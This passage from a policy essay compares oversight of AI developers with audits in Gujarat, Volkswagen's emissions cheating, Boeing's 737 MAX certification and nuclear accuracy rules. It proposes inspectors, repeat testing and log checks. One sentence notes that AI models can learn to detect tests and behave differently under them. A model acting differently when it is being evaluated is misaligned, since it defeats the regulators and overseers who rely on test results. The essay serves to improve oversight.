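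AI regulators could copy much of the audit experiment. They could assign evaluators to developers at random, pay the evaluators from a levy on the industry, and have a second evaluator repeat one test in five. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 look more like Gujarat's usual system, because each developer obtains its own auditor. But random assignment works better when there are many auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, while only a few organisations can competently test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, so a developer could get to know all of them.

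### Volkswagen's emissions software

A carmaker needs a certificate from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a model in the United States. The company normally runs the emissions tests itself and submits the results, and the EPA repeats only some of them. From 2008 Volkswagen sold Americans diesel cars with software that detected official tests from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The software switched the emissions controls fully on during a test and weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

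Official laboratories could repeat the standard test and get the same reassuring result each time. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, exposed the problem almost by accident. It wanted to show European regulators that diesel cars could run cleanly, so it hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on the road in the United States. The contract was worth well under $100,000. The engineers put portable instruments in three cars and drove them in ordinary traffic. Two were Volkswagens that had passed in the laboratory, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, generally complied.

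The engineers published their results in May 2014, and Volkswagen gave regulators false explanations for more than a year. By August 2015 the EPA and California had made clear that they would not approve the 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation. That month an employee ignored his instructions and told Californian officials that the cars behaved differently during tests. Volkswagen formally admitted the truth on 3 September.

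Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies in 2017 and paid $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. It had already agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion to buy back cars, compensate owners and reduce pollution in the United States. The company has put the worldwide cost at more than €30 billion. An American court sentenced one manager to seven years in prison.

Most of the legal threat existed before Volkswagen sold the first of these cars. The EPA could seek up to $37,500 per car, or about $18 billion for the 482,000 cars it first identified. In 1998 seven makers of truck engines had agreed to a settlement worth about $1 billion over similar software. Even so, Volkswagen cheated for seven years. The people responsible probably thought the chance of discovery was close to zero, and they would have been right if regulators had relied only on the laboratory test.

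The case also suggests that the earlier guess of a 2 percent chance that each person who knows of a lie will report it within five years may be too high. About 40 employees later destroyed evidence. If 40 people had known from the start, that guess would imply a 55 percent chance that at least one would report the lie within five years. The only known disclosure to regulators came after seven years, when outsiders had already found the excess emissions.

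Volkswagen's engineers deliberately programmed their software to detect tests, but AI models can learn to do this without anyone intending it. In both cases, regulators need tests that the product does not detect. The West Virginia researchers needed only a few cars, some instruments and a public road, but outsiders cannot run their own tests on a model that stays inside the company.

### Boeing and delegated certification

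The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying a new aircraft on its behalf, while the manufacturers continue to pay them. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of the Boeing employees in this role who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, according to a House committee's 2020 report on the 737 MAX.

The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilot. Boeing designed it for unusual high-speed manoeuvres and later extended it to much lower speeds. In November 2016 one of Boeing's senior technical pilots discovered the extension in a simulator. According to facts Boeing later accepted, he and a colleague concealed it from the FAA group that decided how much training pilots needed. The group then left MCAS out of its report, and airlines' manuals did not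 mention it.

Other Boeing employees had told a different part of the FAA about the change, so one office had information that would have exposed the false account given to another. An AI regulator can make the same mistake if the officials who receive incident reports do not compare them with developers' answers to their colleagues.

Boeing had a strong reason to keep the training short. Airlines wanted pilots of older 737s to switch to the new model without expensive simulator sessions, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required them. In October 2018 and March 2019, MCAS repeatedly pushed down the noses of two aircraft after faulty sensor readings, and both crashed, killing 346 people.

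In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA. The department agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing complied with the agreement. Boeing promised to pay over $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines and $500 million to the victims' families. The criminal penalty was only $243.6 million, the amount Boeing estimated it had saved by avoiding simulator training, so it was too small to deter under the deterrence formula.

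The case continued for almost five more years. In May 2024 the department said that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea bargain that December. In 2025 the department made a new deal that required Boeing to pay or invest another $1.1 billion but spared it a conviction. O'Connor criticised the deal but dismissed the case on 6 November 2025, and lawyers for some of the families said they would appeal. Prosecutors charged only one individual, the pilot who had made the discovery. He was acquitted in 2022 after his lawyers argued that he was a scapegoat and that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him.

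The law against deceiving the government did not protect passengers, even though individuals could go to prison for breaking it. The FAA learned the truth from crash investigations and from internal messages that surfaced afterwards. Congress responded in December 2020 by giving the FAA more control over the manufacturers' employees who do certification work on its behalf, and by explicitly requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical systems, including ones that act without the pilot's input.

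AI regulators rely on company staff even more than the FAA did. The Boeing employees who certified aircraft had formal duties to the agency, which could remove them from the role. The engineers who test models under Article 55 of the AI Act answer only to their employer.

### Nuclear power's accuracy rule

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a general honesty rule that goes further than the AI laws. Since the end of 1987, anything a plant operator tells the NRC must be "complete and accurate in all material respects". The records that the NRC requires operators to keep must meet the same standard, so a false entry in a maintenance log breaks the rule even if nobody sends it to the agency. Operators also have a duty, broader than any in SB 53, to report within two working days any information they find that has significant implications for public safety, even if no other rule requires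 it.

The NRC does not have to prove intent, though intent affects the punishment. Fines can exceed $350,000 per violation per day, and a separate rule covers individuals who deliberately submit false information. Before 1987, the agency's main charge for an inaccurate report was "material false statement". It wanted to keep that label for serious cases, so a new rule that year gave it a milder charge for careless errors. AI regulators could use a similar charge for a wrong figure in a system card.

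The accuracy rule has always operated alongside inspectors, so the industry's record is not evidence of what the threat of a fine would achieve by itself. The NRC started placing its own inspectors at power stations in the late 1970s and has normally kept at least two at each site. They can enter the plant and look at its records, and operators are not allowed to warn staff that an inspector has arrived. The agency moves inspectors to another plant after some years so that they do not grow too close to the people they watch.

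The combination can still fail, as it did at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2001 the NRC feared that nozzles on the lids of some reactors were cracking, and it wanted plants to check them by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's operator, FirstEnergy, gave a misleading account of its earlier inspections, and the NRC agreed to let the reactor run until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the high-pressure cooling water. The plant stayed shut for about two years.

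FirstEnergy paid a $5.45 million fine to the NRC in 2005 and $28 million to settle a criminal case in 2006. Juries convicted two of its former workers of deceiving the regulator. Inspectors had been at the site throughout, and some NRC staff saw warning signs in 2000 but did not follow them up. The corroded area was very hard to reach while the reactor was running, so the agency relied on the company's description of the part it most needed to check itself.

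A resident inspector may be able to check more of what happens on an AI company's servers than inside a reactor, provided the inspector can read the logs. For example, inspectors could confirm whether a monitoring system was switched on the previous spring.

### How AI differs from these industries

Only a few companies build the most capable AI models. The statistical methods that work on 40,000 taxpayers or 473 factories would reveal little about six developers, and no regulator could run an experiment like Gujarat's with them. But so few developers would be easier to inspect in person. The United States has more than 50 nuclear sites, so placing two resident inspectors at each takes more than 100 people. Six AI developers would need only 12, and even an understaffed office could find that many if it had the legal right to place them there.

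AI products also change much faster. Volkswagen sold the same family of engines for years, so a road test in 2013 was still informative about cars on sale in 2015. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and METR was already testing GPT-5.6 Sol by June. A yearly audit could miss a model's entire time as the company's flagship. In Gujarat, the second team usually repeated a measurement within about ten days. Repeating AI tests this way would require developers to keep an unchanged copy of each model, along with the tools and settings used in its tests.

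The older industries also have agreed units and methods. The West Virginia engineers could compare their readings with a legal limit in grams per mile, and Gujarat's auditors and checkers followed the same procedures. AI evaluators have no equivalent for most dangerous capabilities, as METR's three very different estimates for one model showed. If two evaluators disagreed about a model's hacking ability, a regulator could not tell whether one had been dishonest, and it would be unfair to cut an evaluator's pay on that basis. But many statements in a system card concern simple facts, such as whether the company ran a test, how many attempts it made and which safeguards were on. Inspectors could check those against the logs now.

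The timing of harm may matter most. A tax office can recover unpaid tax with interest, and a country can tolerate a tax gap of 15 percent. False reports to Gujarat's pollution regulator did lasting harm, but the harm built up gradually, which gave the regulator time to improve its information. Boeing's settlement came almost two years after the second crash. Any penalty for a false statement about a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might also come after people had died.

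Regulators of cars, aircraft and reactors can act before a lawsuit because companies need their permission to sell or operate. Volkswagen admitted cheating on emissions tests when it risked having no 2016 diesel models to sell in the United States, months before the Justice Department sued. The FAA can ground an aircraft, and the NRC can shut a reactor. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw an AI model, but neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires developers to get approval before releasing one. A regulator that doubts a company's answers therefore cannot withhold approval until it gets better ones.
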